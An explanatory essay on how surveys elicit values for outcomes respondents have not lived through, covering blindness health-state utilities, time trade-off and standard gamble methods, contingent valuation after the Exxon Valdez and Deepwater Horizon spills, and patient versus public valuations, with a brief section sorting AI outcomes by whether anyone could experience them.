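# Eliciting Public Values for AI Outcomes That People Have Not Experienced

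## What does it mean to value an outcome before living through it?

Preference elicitation means finding out, usually by survey, how strongly people prefer one outcome to another. Health services use it when deciding which treatments to fund, and economists use it to estimate how much the public would pay to preserve a species. Many respondents have never lived through the outcome they are asked to value. Their answers are hard to interpret because people who live with the outcome may value it differently. A government that has both sets of answers has to decide how much weight to give each.

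Blindness is a well-studied case. In May 2022, interviewers in Newcastle, London and Edinburgh asked 245 members of the British public to value eleven descriptions of failing sight, ending with total blindness. The descriptions followed the course of a rare inherited eye disease that none of the respondents had. *Health state utilities associated with X-linked retinitis pigmentosa (XLRP)* (Matza, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that blindness averaged 0.271 on a scale where 0 is being dead and 1 is full health. On average, respondents treated ten years of blindness as worth about 2.7 years of full health, and 16.3% of them rated it worse than being dead. They spoke of becoming a burden and of missing colour and their families' faces. But twenty respondents preferred blindness to at least one of the states of badly damaged sight, and one of them said that a person can adapt to being blind.

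People with the disease had already objected to an earlier version of the descriptions. In that draft, written with doctors, people with very poor sight could not manage daily activities without help. Three men with the disease and the wife of one of them replied that the men did the laundry, made the beds, cooked some meals and took public transport to familiar places, although they needed help with shopping and money. The researchers corrected the description, and the value of 0.271 is for the corrected version. Matza and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much it differs from the values that patients would give.

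When researchers ask people with very poor sight, their answers differ from the public's, but not always in the same direction. In *QALYs versus Experience* (2008), a lecture to health economists, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman says that the public usually fears illness more than patients suffer from it, so patients give their own condition the higher value. *Healthcare stakeholder perceptions of vision loss* (2019), an article in *Survey of Ophthalmology*, reports the opposite for legal blindness in the United States, which legally blind patients valued at 0.47 and the general public at 0.86. Part of the gap between 0.86 and the British 0.271 is probably due to respondents picturing different conditions. In the United States, legal blindness means vision of 20/200 or worse in both eyes, which leaves many people with some useful sight, whereas the British respondents saw a black box where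 the other descriptions had a photograph.

### Preferences and the four kinds of utility

A sighted person who would give up years of life to avoid blindness has an *ex ante preference*, a preference between outcomes held before living through them. A blind person who answers the same question expresses an *experienced preference*, one held by someone who is living through the outcome or has done so. A preference can be partly both, because it compares at least two outcomes and a person may have lived through only one of them. Someone born blind, for example, knows blindness thoroughly but has to imagine sight. Brunes, Hansen and Heir (2019), in *Loneliness among adults with visual impairment*, interviewed 736 members of the Norwegian association of blind and partially sighted people, 43% of whom had been visually impaired from birth.

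Neither kind of preference records how blindness feels. Economists and psychologists use the word "utility" for both preferences and feelings, and *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) set out the vocabulary that most later work follows. The title refers to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who used "utility" to mean pleasure and pain.

*Decision utility* is the weight an outcome has in a person's choice. Researchers infer it from what people choose or say they would choose. The British figure of 0.271 is a decision utility. Interviewers asked respondents to compare ten years of blindness with shorter periods in full health, and looked for the period that respondents considered equally good.

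*Predicted utility* is how good or bad a person expects an outcome to feel. A sighted respondent who expects blindness to bring years of misery may be right or wrong. Such predictions usually influence choices, which is why people confuse predicted utility with decision utility, but the two can differ. Someone might expect to be fairly cheerful if blind and still give up several years of life to keep seeing their children. Kahneman doubts that respondents in such surveys make much of a prediction. He argues that a sighted person's valuation of blindness measures how afraid of it they are. Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025) attributes the problem to what people imagine, which tends to be the event of going blind and seldom the ordinary life of someone who has been blind for years.

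*Experienced utility* is how good or bad the outcome feels while it lasts, moment by moment. To measure it, a researcher could contact blind people at random points in the day and ask how they feel at that instant. Kahneman and colleagues call each such reading instant utility. They add the readings up over time, with every moment counting equally, to get the total utility of a whole episode. (Their article uses "experienced utility" broadly enough to take in memories as well. The narrower sense, the feeling of the moment, is the one that keeps the four terms apart.)

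*Remembered utility* is how good or bad a person later judges a past experience to have been. A patient who loses her sight for a year and regains it after an operation can report how bad the year was, but her report may not equal the sum of what she felt each day.

Much of what blind people tell researchers about their lives is closest to the last of these, since Kahneman treats questions about life satisfaction as asking for remembered utility. *Well-Being of Canadian Adolescents Who are Blind or Have Low Vision* (2026) reports high subjective well-being among 64.3% of the blind and low-vision group, against 75.4% of adolescents without visual disabilities. The gap in high life satisfaction was wider, at 37.0% against 51.9%. Brunes and colleagues classed 19.7% of their Norwegian sample as severely lonely, compared with 2.7% or 5.9% of the general population, depending on the questionnaire.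 The two groups answered different questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain. In *Is Blindness The "Worst Ailment"?*, a response to an American opinion survey, the charity Prevent Blindness claims that living with blindness is challenging but less dreadful than people suppose. The Canadian figures are consistent with that claim, but also with blindness, and the way other people treat those who have it, making life worse on average.

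Experienced utility should not be treated as the truth that the other three estimate imperfectly. Reports of feeling have their own faults. *Misimagining the Unimaginable*, a paper on why healthy people and patients disagree about disability, concludes that patients misreport their well-being and that healthy people mispredict it. Kahneman and colleagues also limit their analysis to situations in which someone has already judged, on separate grounds, that feeling is a relevant standard, and they say plainly that not all situations are like this. A person who wants to keep her sight so that she can stay independent is not mistaken, even if she would have been just as cheerful without it.

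### Who answers, and what they value

Arguments about surveys of this kind often confuse who should answer with what they should value. Brazier, Rowen and colleagues (2017), in *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation*, separate the two in a small table. Respondents may be members of the general public or patients, and either group may value a hypothetical state described to them or their own current state. The version below keeps their cell numbering and adds blindness as the example.

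| | General public | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| **Hypothetical state** | Cell 1: sighted people value a description of blindness | Cell 2: people with an eye disease value a description of blindness, which they have not reached |
| **Own current state** | Cell 3: a large sample of the population value their own health, whatever it is, and a few of them are blind | Cell 4: blind people value their own condition |

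The British survey sits in cell 1, as do most of the surveys behind official health values. The older research literature mostly compares cell 1 with cell 4, which changes both who answers and what they are valuing. If blind patients give 0.47 where the public gives 0.86, the two groups may have different priorities, or the gap may arise because the patients are valuing a condition they live with while the public is valuing a written description. Cell 2 would help separate these explanations because it asks patients to value a description instead of their own condition.

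Cell 3 is the newest of the four. Researchers have filled it by asking very large samples, such as about 45,000 people in Sweden, to value their own health. The method suits common and mild conditions. It works poorly for a condition like blindness, partly because severe states are rare in any general sample and partly because these surveys classify health with the EQ-5D, a standard questionnaire that covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression, but not sight. According to Matza and colleagues, several studies found that the EQ-5D could not distinguish people with visual impairment from people without it.

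Health economists have taken to calling the values in cell 3 of the table "experience-based", but values that come from a trade-off task do not measure experienced utility. A blind person who is asked how many years of full health would be as good as ten more years of blindness has to imagine full sight, ten years without change, and death at the end of them. The answer is a preference over hypothetical futures, and so a decision utility, even though experience informs it. Brazier and colleagues think the label is misleading and use "own health state valuation" instead. They add that people who have been ill for a long time may find full health as hard to picture as healthy people find illness.

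They also point out that patients are members of the public, and that their experience of the state is what matters in this context. A retired teacher who is blind could be counted as a patient or as a member of the public, depending on how the researcher recruited her.

### Why public bodies want these values

A health service with a fixed budget has to compare very different treatments, such as a gene therapy that might preserve sight and a drug that prolongs the lives of people with heart disease. The common unit is the *quality-adjusted life year*, or QALY, which is one year of life multiplied by the value of the health state in which the person lives it. Ten years in full health equal 10 QALYs. Ten years of legal blindness equal 4.7 QALYs using the American patients' value and 8.6 using the American public's. A treatment that gave a legally blind person ten years of full health would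 therefore add 5.3 QALYs using the patients' value and 1.4 using the public's. If the service pays a fixed amount per QALY, it should pay almost four times as much for the same treatment when it uses the patients' value.

Matza and colleagues produced their figures for this use. Companies were developing gene therapies for the disease, and the agencies that judge such treatments would need values for each of its stages. Several of the researchers worked for Janssen, a drug company, and a lower value for blindness makes any treatment that prevents it look more worthwhile. This is a reason to want values from patients as well, though it isn't evidence that the figure is wrong.

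Economists value most goods by looking at prices, but nobody sells years of sight. When a public service buys a treatment for a patient, the price reflects a negotiation with the manufacturer, not what sight is worth to the person who might lose it. For this eye disease, there was no treatment on the market and so no price to look up. The survival of a species has no market price because people who pay nothing towards it benefit as much as people who pay. Economists therefore rely on surveys to value such outcomes. Dolan and Kahneman (2008), in *Interpretations of utility and their implications for the valuation of health*, note that the methods economists built for non-market goods rest on decision utility, and they doubt that it can yield meaningful data on what different experiences are like.

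Prices would not settle the matter even if they existed, because they too are evidence about what people choose. Economists have traditionally replied that choices are enough evidence, since sensible people choose what will make them feel best. Kahneman and colleagues answer with an imaginary patient who has profound amnesia and two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. Each morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between the toasters, and no one could infer the pain from his choices. People with ordinary memories would learn to avoid the faulty toaster after a day or two. But people cannot learn this way from permanent blindness, because it happens only once and they cannot make the earlier choice again.

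### Three groups of AI outcomes

Surveys about artificial intelligence also ask people to value outcomes they may not have lived through. These outcomes fall roughly into three groups, based on whose experience a researcher could consult.

Some people already live with the outcomes in the first group, such as talking to chatbots every day or working alongside AI systems. Others do not, and researchers can ask both. They can therefore fill all four cells of the table, much as they can for blindness, and measure all four kinds of utility: what people would choose, what they expect, how they feel while using the system and how they look back on it.

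A society in which machines do most paid work belongs to the second group. Nobody has lived in one, so the bottom row of the table is empty. People who are unemployed or retired know what it is like to be without a job, but they know it in a society where most adults of working age have one, and that may account for much of how it feels. Researchers can collect ex ante preferences and predictions, but they have no reports from people living in such a society to compare them with. If the change came gradually, people could report how it was going while there was still time to change course.

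The third group consists of outcomes that nobody could report on or reverse, mainly human extinction and the permanent loss of human control over AI. After extinction, nobody is left to feel or remember anything, so apart from the manner of dying, there is no experienced utility to predict. Researchers can study only how much weight living people give to extinction in their choices. People might well survive a permanent loss of control, and their lives might be good or bad, but they could not use what they learned to reverse it.

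The grouping is a way to organize cases, and no survey or theory established it. Its boundaries are loose. An illustrator who has lost all commissions to image generators has lived through a small part of the second group, and outcomes will move from the second group to the first if they happen. People also disagree about whether a particular loss of control would be permanent, and therefore about whether it belongs in the third group.

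## How do surveys put a value on something respondents have never had?

When an outcome has no market price, researchers describe it and ask respondents what they would give up to gain or avoid it. Health economists usually ask how many years of life respondents would give up or what risk of dying they would accept, and environmental economists usually ask how much money they would pay. Both use *stated preference methods*, which infer values from hypothetical choices rather than purchases.

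### Giving up years or accepting a risk

The *time trade-off*, the method behind the British value for blindness, compares ten years in a described state of health with a shorter time in full health, each ending in death. The interviewer varies the shorter time until the respondent finds the two equally good. Suppose, to invent a case, that this happens at seven years. If v is the value of the state and a year of full health counts as 1, then

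10 × v = 7 × 1, so v = 7/10 = 0.7.

Respondents consider some states worse than being dead, so no period of full health, however short, can match them. Surveys commonly solve this by adding ten years of full health before the ten years in the state. Suppose a respondent considers that twenty-year life as good as four years of full health. The state's value, v, then satisfies 10 + 10v = 4, so v = −0.6.

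The formula weights every year equally. People who care less about distant years give up the last few more readily, so the formula makes the state look worse than they think it is. A respondent who discounts the future by 5% a year and settles on seven years values the state at about 0.75, rather than the 0.7 the formula gives, because seven years are worth 5.79 to her and ten years are worth 7.72.

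The *standard gamble* replaces the lost years with a risk of death. The respondent can live in the state for certain, or take a treatment that restores full health with probability p and otherwise kills her at once. The interviewer varies p until she is indifferent. With being dead set at 0,

v = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.

If the respondent is indifferent at an 85% chance of a cure (an invented figure), the state is worth 0.85. But someone who hates gambling with her life will demand a higher chance, which makes the state look better than she thinks it is. Brazier and colleagues list this effect among several unknowns in both tasks. Respondents may picture a condition that never changes, as the interviewer asks them to, or they may allow for getting used to it, and nobody knows how much this affects their answers.

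No survey could cover every state of health one by one. Even with only three levels for each of its five dimensions, the EQ-5D questionnaire describes 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243 states. Researchers therefore ask each respondent about a few states and use a regression to estimate how much each problem takes away from full health. The result is a *value set*, a table that gives a value to every state the questionnaire can describe. An official value may therefore belong to a combination of problems that no respondent even considered. (Value sets built from people's own health, as in Sweden, replace the imagined states with current ones but use the same kind of regression.)

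### Contingent valuation

Environmental economists ask about *willingness to pay*, the most a person would pay for a change, or *willingness to accept*, the least they would take to go without it. In *contingent valuation*, they ask about the whole change at once, usually as a vote on a public programme with a stated cost. The method is called "contingent" because the values depend on the simulated market that the survey presents (Portney, 1994, *The Contingent Valuation Debate*).

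The best-known example is a national survey that the State of Alaska paid for after the Exxon Valdez oil spill. The tanker hit a reef in Prince William Sound in March 1989 and spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil. *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use* (Carson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2003) describes the survey in detail. The researchers spent eighteen months developing the questionnaire, with six focus groups and four pilot surveys, before professional interviewers took it into people's homes.

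Each interview lasted about 40 minutes, and the interviewer spent almost half of that time giving information. She showed maps and photographs of the Sound and described how far the oil had spread. She gave the number of dead birds alongside the number alive before the spill, which for murres, a black and white seabird, was 16,600 bodies out of an estimated 350,000 birds. She also said that the spill threatened no Alaskan bird species with extinction and that scientists expected the populations to recover within three to five years. Then she described a plan to prevent another spill like it over the next ten years, in which two Coast Guard ships would escort every tanker through the Sound. Households would pay for the plan through a one-time extra federal tax. Just before the vote, she read out reasons other people had given for opposing the plan, so that nobody would feel awkward about refusing.

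Each respondent heard one of four prices, assigned at random. At $10, 67% voted for the plan, and support fell to 52% at $30, 51% at $60 and 34% at $120. The interviewer then offered a second price, higher after a yes and lower after a no, and asked respondents to explain their votes. Where theory did not clearly favor one design, the researchers chose the one that would lower the final figure. For example, they showed no photographs of oiled birds and counted "not sure" as a no.

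A yes at $60 shows only that a household would pay at least $60. One cautious way to turn such votes into an average is to credit everyone with the lowest amount that fits the votes. Suppose that a plan to save a wetland wins 60% of the vote at $10, 40% at $50 and 20% at $100 (invented figures). Then 40% of households count as willing to pay nothing, 20% count as $10, 20% as $50 and 20% as $100, so the average is at least

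0.2 × 10 + 0.2 × 50 + 0.2 × 100 = $32.

For the Alaskan plan, the same method gives $53.60. But the original report to the state used the median, about $30, the price half of households would accept. Multiplied by the number of English-speaking households, the median comes to $2.8 billion. The cautious average of $53.60 gives $4.87 billion, and an average from a smooth curve fitted to the same votes gives $7.19 billion. With the same votes, the choice of statistic changed the total by a factor of two and a half.

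### Discrete choice experiments

A *discrete choice experiment* estimates the value of each feature of an outcome separately. A researcher studying a wetland might vary its area, the number of bird species, whether it has a reed bed, and the yearly cost to each household. Respondents see a series of cards, each with two or three versions of the wetland (often including the wetland as it is now, at no cost), and pick one version from each card. The researcher varies the features independently, so the choices show how much each one matters to respondents.

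The analysis assumes that people choose the option with the highest utility, and that utility is a weighted sum of the features plus a random part that the researcher cannot observe. Call the weighted sum V. In the most common model, the probability of choosing option A over option B is

1 / (1 + e^−(V_A − V_B)),

and a computer searches for the weights, or coefficients, that make the observed choices most likely. Suppose that a reed bed gets a coefficient of 0.6 and each dollar of cost gets −0.02 (again, invented numbers). The willingness to pay for the reed bed is the cost that exactly cancels it:

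0.6 − 0.02 × cost = 0, so cost = 0.6/0.02 = 30.

The model predicts that half of respondents would choose the wetland with the reed bed at $30 over an otherwise identical free one. The share rises to 55% at $20 and falls to 40% at $50. The coefficients mean little on their own, because doubling both would make people's choices more predictable without changing the $30 price at which respondents split evenly.

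Health economists use the same design with years of life in place of money. A single survey can value many versions of an outcome, including ones not shown on any card, which is an advantage over contingent valuation. But this requires assuming that the values of features add up, so that a reed bed is worth the same in a wetland full of birds as in an empty one, unless the researcher includes an interaction between the two features in the model.

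### The Exxon Valdez dispute and the 1993 panel

Most of the $2.8 billion was for *passive-use value*, the value people place on something apart from using it, which cannot be observed in their behaviour. Few Americans will ever visit Prince William Sound, but many may care that it exists in good condition. According to *Contingent Valuation* (Carson, 2012), a rival estimate that counted only lost recreation in the Sound came to about $4 million. A federal court had ruled in 1989 that the public could claim compensation for lost passive use, so the oil industry had a strong interest in whether surveys could measure it.

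Contingent valuation was still a new method at the time of the Exxon Valdez spill. *Measuring nonuse damages using contingent valuation* (Desvousges, 2010) counts only two nationally prominent studies of changes in water quality before the spill, and neither valued a major oil spill at sea. Exxon paid for research on the method's weaknesses and held a conference on it, which concluded overall that contingent valuation is unreliable. By then, the company had settled with the state and federal governments for $1 billion in natural resource damages, in addition to the more than $2 billion it spent on response and restoration.

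The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the federal agency in charge of writing rules for such claims, asked a panel of six to judge the dispute. Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, both Nobel laureates in economics, chaired the panel, and the survey researcher Howard Schuman was a member. The panel concluded that the surveys can produce estimates "reliable enough to be the starting point of a judicial process" (Arrow, Solow and colleagues, 1993, *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*).

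The panel reached this verdict even though it agreed with many of the critics' complaints. Respondents may forget that their budget is limited, and might offer $50 to prevent one oil spill without considering that they couldn't afford to give as much to every worthy cause. Their offers may also reflect the pleasure of supporting a good cause, which economists call a "warm glow".

Many of the panel's requirements follow from these complaints. The panel wanted researchers to draw a random sample and preferably interview people face to face. Interviewers should describe the programme accurately, remind respondents of similar places that remain undamaged and of other uses for their money, and ask them to vote for or against the programme at a fixed cost. The panel distrusted open questions such as "What is the most you would pay?", because people rarely price public goods in daily life and can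 name a huge sum to make a point without having to pay it. It also wanted respondents to be able to decline to vote, and interviewers to ask everyone who did vote to explain their choice.

Arrow and colleagues also preferred willingness to pay, although they acknowledged that it is the wrong measure for damage already done. The public owned an unpolluted coast, so the correct question is how much people would accept as compensation for its loss. The panel feared that respondents would give unrealistically high answers to that question, so it chose willingness to pay, which would produce a lower figure.

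Finally, the panel put the burden of proof on whoever designed the survey. It would judge the findings unreliable if the survey had any of these faults:

- many people refused the interview or the valuation question
- answers did not respond adequately to the size of the damage
- respondents did not understand the task
- respondents did not believe that the environment would fully recover, where the description said it would
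- respondents could not explain their votes by the cost or value of the programme

### The Deepwater Horizon survey

Government economists had a chance to apply these lessons after the explosion on BP's Deepwater Horizon rig in 2010, which released about 134 million gallons of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. NOAA oversaw a survey by twenty researchers, four of whom had worked on the Exxon Valdez study. The team spent more than three years designing it and interviewed 3,656 adults at home between October 2013 and July 2014.

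The interviewers told respondents that another spill would happen within fifteen years and that a programme could prevent all of its harm. Each household would pay a one-time tax for it. The researchers randomly assigned each respondent one of five tax amounts and one of two descriptions of the damage. The shorter description covered oiled marshes, dead birds and lost recreation trips. The longer one added harm to dolphins, deep-water corals, snails, young fish and young sea turtles.

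| One-time tax | In favour, smaller set of injuries | In favour, larger set of injuries |
|---|---|---|
| $15 | 52.2% | 57.7% |
| $65 | 43.5% | 48.8% |
| $135 | 35.6% | 38.0% |
| $265 | 28.3% | 34.6% |
| $435 | 24.2% | 28.1% |

Support fell as the tax rose and was higher for the larger set of injuries at every tax level. The cautious average was $136 per household for the smaller set and $153 for the larger one. Multiplying $153 by about 112.6 million households gives a total of $17.2 billion. BP's 2016 settlement was $20.8 billion, including $8.8 billion for natural resources. The reasoning behind those amounts is confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much the survey influenced them.

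About $122 of the $153 comes from the 28.1% of respondents who voted yes at $435. The estimate is a lower bound only if those people meant their answers. If a fifth of the sample would vote yes at any price to show they care about the Gulf, their votes account for most of the average, and a higher top price would have raised it further. Another concern is the response rate, which was 48%, compared with 75% for the Exxon Valdez survey, although the researchers weighted the results and sent a separate questionnaire to households that had not taken part.

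### Do people pay more for more?

The comparison between the two descriptions is a *scope test*, a check that respondents value a larger amount of a good more than a smaller amount. Scope tests became prominent largely because of an experiment in which Desvousges and colleagues asked visitors to a shopping mall what they would pay to stop migratory birds from dying in ponds full of waste oil. Some read that the measure would save 2,000 birds, others 20,000 and others 200,000. The average offer was about the same for each number. Critics concluded that people were offering to pay for the good feeling of helping, or "warm glow", which didn't depend on how many birds were saved.

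However, the questionnaire also described the deaths as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the bird population, so a respondent who thought in percentages would have seen little difference. Carson remarks that many professional ecologists might have answered the same way. When Michael Hanemann later repeated the experiment in a mall with losses of 1% and 10% of the population, people offered significantly more to prevent the larger loss.

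Other surveys have passed too. Carson counted thirty tests in which different groups valued different amounts of a good and the larger amount received the higher value. In two large face-to-face surveys, about chemical deposits off Los Angeles and a conservation zone in Australia, people offered almost twice as much for the larger good. These results refute the claim that respondents always ignore scope, but they don't show how often surveys fail, because the count includes only successes. Carson accepts that failures are common when surveys involve small probabilities or ask people to value parts of a programme separately, such as the individual species it would protect.

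It is harder to say how large the difference should be. In the Gulf survey, respondents offered 12.5% more for a list of injuries that added dolphins, corals and turtles. The researchers report that formal tests supported the effect of scope, but the two averages differ by $17 with a standard error of about $9, which would be weak evidence on its own. The panel asked for "adequate" responsiveness without defining the term. Economic theory doesn't settle the question either, because most people care less about each additional bird than about the first few.

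Some critics propose a stricter test. If a programme has two parts, the value of the first plus the value of the second (for people who already have the first) should equal the value of both together. Carson objects that people fail this test even with goods they know well. Ian Bateman and colleagues tested students with coffee and pizza, and the values did not add up. This defends surveys against the charge that they are worse than markets, but only by showing that familiar purchases have the same problem.

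### Would they really pay?

*Hypothetical bias* is the difference between what people say they would pay and what they pay when the money is real. Early tests found a lot of it. In one experiment that Arrow and colleagues reviewed, researchers asked people to contribute to a fund that would keep water flowing in two Montana rivers where rare fish spawned. More people agreed when the contribution was hypothetical than when it was due immediately. Those who agreed offered similar amounts in both cases, so the exaggeration was mostly in how many people said yes. In a survey about strawberries, respondents overstated how much they would buy at each price by as much as 50%.

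In a 2005 meta-analysis, James Murphy and colleagues found that the typical exaggeration was lower. The median ratio of hypothetical to real offers was 1.35, though a few extreme results pulled the mean up. Carson doubts that this finding applies to good contingent valuation surveys. In many of the experiments, he argues, researchers repeatedly told students that their answers would have no effect, whereas a well-designed survey tells people that the government will take their answers into account.

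His alternative is that people answer honestly when honesty serves them. If a respondent believes that the survey may influence a decision, and that she will have to pay if the programme goes ahead, then her best strategy in a single yes-or-no vote is to tell the truth. If she lies, she risks paying more than the programme is worth to her or losing one she would gladly have bought at that price. Economists call such a survey *consequential*. Requests for donations don't meet these conditions, because someone who wants the Montana rivers protected can gain by promising money to encourage the campaign to start and then leaving other people to pay.

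Carson also cites a meta-analysis that he carried out with colleagues, covering 83 studies and 616 comparisons between contingent valuation and estimates from behaviour, such as how far people travel to a fishing site. The survey estimates averaged 0.89 times the others. Comparisons with real votes on similar ballot measures have also come out well. The trouble is that these checks work only for goods that leave some trace in behaviour, while surveys are most needed for goods that leave none. (He found signs of selective publication as well, with published ratios tending to be either close to one or very large.)

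It therefore matters whether respondents accept the premise, and researchers can only encourage them to. The Gulf team sent each household a letter from the Department of Commerce stressing the study's importance for policy, and interviewers went over it again before they began. In the earlier survey, Carson and colleagues asked respondents afterwards what they had assumed. Nearly a quarter had expected less damage than the interviewer described, and a similar share had expected more. About a third doubted that the escort ships would prevent most of the damage. Almost 18% protested, unprompted, that Exxon should pay the whole cost. When the researchers adjusted the results as if everyone had accepted the description and nobody had protested, the median rose from $30 to $48. People had therefore voted partly on the plan they expected to get rather than only on the one described. A description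 of an unfamiliar illness has the same problem, because respondents fill its gaps with what they already believe.

### Are there values to report?

All of this assumes that people have a value in mind and that a careful interviewer can bring it out. Hausman (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, argues that respondents are often "inventing their answers on the fly". He calls the method "hopeless" and says its results should have "zero weight" in public decisions until researchers solve its problems. *From Hopeless to Curious?* (2013), a reply to Hausman, argues that this dismissal is unwarranted but doesn't claim that the method's defenders have won. Hausman had edited the volume of Exxon-sponsored research, and Carson, on the other side of the dispute, had led the study for Alaska.

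Psychologists had raised the same doubt about choices in general. Paul Slovic argues that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, using whatever the question makes prominent. His best evidence comes from pairs of bets, one with a good chance of a modest prize and the other with a small chance of a large one. Many people choose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one, so their choices and prices imply opposite preferences. In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to show that poor experimental design explained this reversal, but they reproduced it.

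In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) tested people on an experience they had just sampled. Students listened to an unpleasant high-pitched noise through headphones for thirty seconds. The researchers then asked some whether they would listen again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. Next, all of them named the lowest payment they would accept to hear the noise for 10, 30 or 60 seconds, with real money at stake. Students who had heard the higher figure asked for about 60 cents on average, compared with about 40 cents for those who had heard the lower one. Their answers were coherent because both groups wanted more money for longer noises, but the general level was arbitrary because it depended on the first number mentioned. The gap between the groups did not close when they repeated the task.

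Plott offered a different account in 1996, the *discovered preference hypothesis*. He agrees that people's first responses to an unfamiliar task are often impulsive and inconsistent, but he thinks they have underlying preferences, which they discover through practice, feedback and real incentives. An experiment by Plott and Kathryn Zeiler (2005) supports this view. In earlier studies, people who had just received a mug demanded about twice as much to sell it as other people would pay to buy one, which suggests that owning something immediately makes people value it more. When Plott and Zeiler trained participants in the pricing procedure, gave them paid practice rounds and kept their answers anonymous, the gap disappeared. Isoni, Loomes and Sugden (2011) confirmed the result for mugs but found that a gap remained for lottery tickets under the same procedure, so training does not remove every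 inconsistency.

Both theories predict that first answers about unfamiliar goods will be unstable, but they differ on what would improve them. If Plott is right, respondents need to choose, see what happens and choose again, and their answers should then settle on the same value wherever they started. If preferences are constructed, practice may make the answers more consistent with each other but still dependent on an arbitrary starting point, so a new starting point would produce a different, equally consistent set of values.

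The Exxon Valdez votes provide some evidence on this. When $60 was the first price, 51% accepted it. Of all the respondents who heard $30 first, only 26% accepted both that price and then $60. There were smaller gaps of the same kind at $30 and $120. Someone who believes preferences are constructed would say that the first price had become an anchor, pulling later judgements towards it. Carson and colleagues instead argue that people who had already agreed to one price suspected that the government would waste the extra money. The votes of people who refused the first price are evidence against simple anchoring. If a high first price had pulled valuations up, a lower second price should have won more support than the same price did when it came first, but that happened in only one of three comparisons.

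A national survey two years later produced almost identical estimates, but this does not settle whether people's values are stable. The survey used the same questionnaire, with the same prices and photographs, and people who construct their answers from the same materials should give the same answers.

The NOAA panel noticed a related pattern in market research, where surveys about new products estimate relative demand better than absolute demand. It suggested that the government carefully value a few standard oil spills, from small to large, and then ask the public whether they would pay more or less to prevent a new spill than to prevent a standard one. Respondents would not have to name or judge a sum of money for the new spill. The standard spills would still need monetary values, and the panel proposed that a jury of experts set them.

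## How well do people predict life in a condition they have never had?

Researchers can check how well the public imagines life with an illness by asking people who have it. On average, people with a physical illness value their own condition more highly than the public does, and in the best-measured case, patients' moods were far better than healthy people expected. But the gap in values is sometimes small and depends on how researchers ask, and mental illness may be an exception.

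### Swedish and British values for the same states

Britain's value set for the EQ-5D comes from members of the public who valued health states described to them. In *Swedish experience-based value sets for EQ-5D health states*, Burström, Sun and colleagues (2013) built a Swedish set from people's valuations of their own health, using postal surveys from Scania in 2004 and Stockholm in 2006. Respondents ticked a level of severity on each of the five dimensions. Then 45,477 of them marked a line from 0 to 10 to show how many years in full health would be as good as ten years in their current health.

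The researchers estimated how much each problem takes away from a starting value of 0.969. (The starting value is below 1 because people who tick "no problems" five times can still have others, such as poor sight.)

| Dimension | Moderate problems | Severe problems | Respondents with severe problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobility | −0.067 | −0.125 | 50 |
| Self-care | −0.028 | −0.028 | 198 |
| Usual activities | −0.101 | −0.136 | 536 |
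| Pain or discomfort | −0.035 | −0.090 | 2,038 |
| Anxiety or depression | −0.055 | −0.208 | 1,322 |

If one or more problems are severe, the value drops by a further 0.043 in total. Someone with severe anxiety or depression and no other problem therefore has a value of 0.969 − 0.208 − 0.043 = 0.718. Severe problems on all five dimensions lower the value to 0.34.

British values go much lower. *Convergent and Discriminant Validity of the Barthel Index and the EQ-5D-3L*, a study of older people in rehabilitation, gives their range as −0.59 to 1. The worst state is therefore much worse than being dead by British values, while a year in it is worth about a third of a year in full health by Swedish values. A treatment that took someone from the worst state to no problems for a year would gain 1.59 QALYs with the British set and 0.63 with the Swedish one. Burström and colleagues report that almost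 every problem lowers the value less in the Swedish set, except problems with usual activities, and that the two sets differ most on severe problems.

Part of this contrast comes from the Swedish question, which used a line that stopped at zero years, so nobody could rate their own health as worse than being dead. The figure of 0.34 is also partly an extrapolation, because only 148 of the 243 possible states occurred among the respondents, and the estimate for severe mobility problems is based on 50 people at most. In the self-care data, severe problems appeared less bad than moderate ones, so the researchers merged the two levels. The surveys also took place in different countries and at different times, which could account for some of the gap even if experience made no difference.

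Still, other patients have produced a similarly narrow range. *An experience- and preference-based EQ-5D-3L value set* drew on an 18-month study of people who had broken a bone, and its values range only from 0.932 to 0.446.

### How large is the gap?

Studies that put the same task to patients and to the public avoid some of these problems, but two reviews of such studies disagree. *A meta-analysis demonstrates no significant differences between patient and population preferences* (Dolders, Zeegers and colleagues, 2006) combined 78 estimates from 33 articles. The average difference between patients' and the public's values was practically zero, both when patients valued their own health and when they valued a description. The paper concluded that health services could use either group's values.

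*Mind the gap*, a doctoral thesis (Peeters, 2011), includes a later meta-analysis of 30 studies, written with Anne Stiggelbout, in which patients gave higher values than the public did. The overall difference was fairly small, at 0.20 standard deviations. On the scale where 1 is full health, the difference was 0.05 with the time trade-off and 0.01 with the standard gamble, and the 0.01 could easily be due to chance. Dislike of gambling tends to raise both groups' values in the standard gamble, which leaves little room for a difference.

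The two reviews may disagree partly because Dolders and colleagues counted several estimates from the same respondents as if they were independent, and partly because Peeters had ten newer studies. Comparing types of study is more useful than averaging over all of them. When patients and the public both valued a written description with the time trade-off, their answers differed by only 0.02. When patients valued their own health, the difference was 0.24, or 2.4 years out of ten. That figure comes from three studies, and Peeters warns that the contrasts between types of study were no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests.

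If the contrast is real, having an illness has little effect on how people value a description of illness, and the gap appears mainly when they value their own lives. One explanation is that a patient's life contains much that the description leaves out. Peeters suggests another explanation, loss aversion, which is the tendency to value something more because one already has it. In *Are patients' judgments of health status really different from the general population?*, Krabbe, Tromp and colleagues (2011) suspect that most of the reported differences come from the measurement methods rather than the patients.

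A small average gap between patients' values and the public's can still matter for a decision. *Do socio-demographic characteristics and/or health status explain the magnitude of differences* studied a large group of people with chronic low back pain and found that their values were 0.069 higher than the public's. The smallest clinically important difference for Dutch patients with this condition is 0.03. The gap also varied with patients' age and state of health, so adding 0.069 to every public value would be wrong for many patients.

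### The moods of dialysis patients

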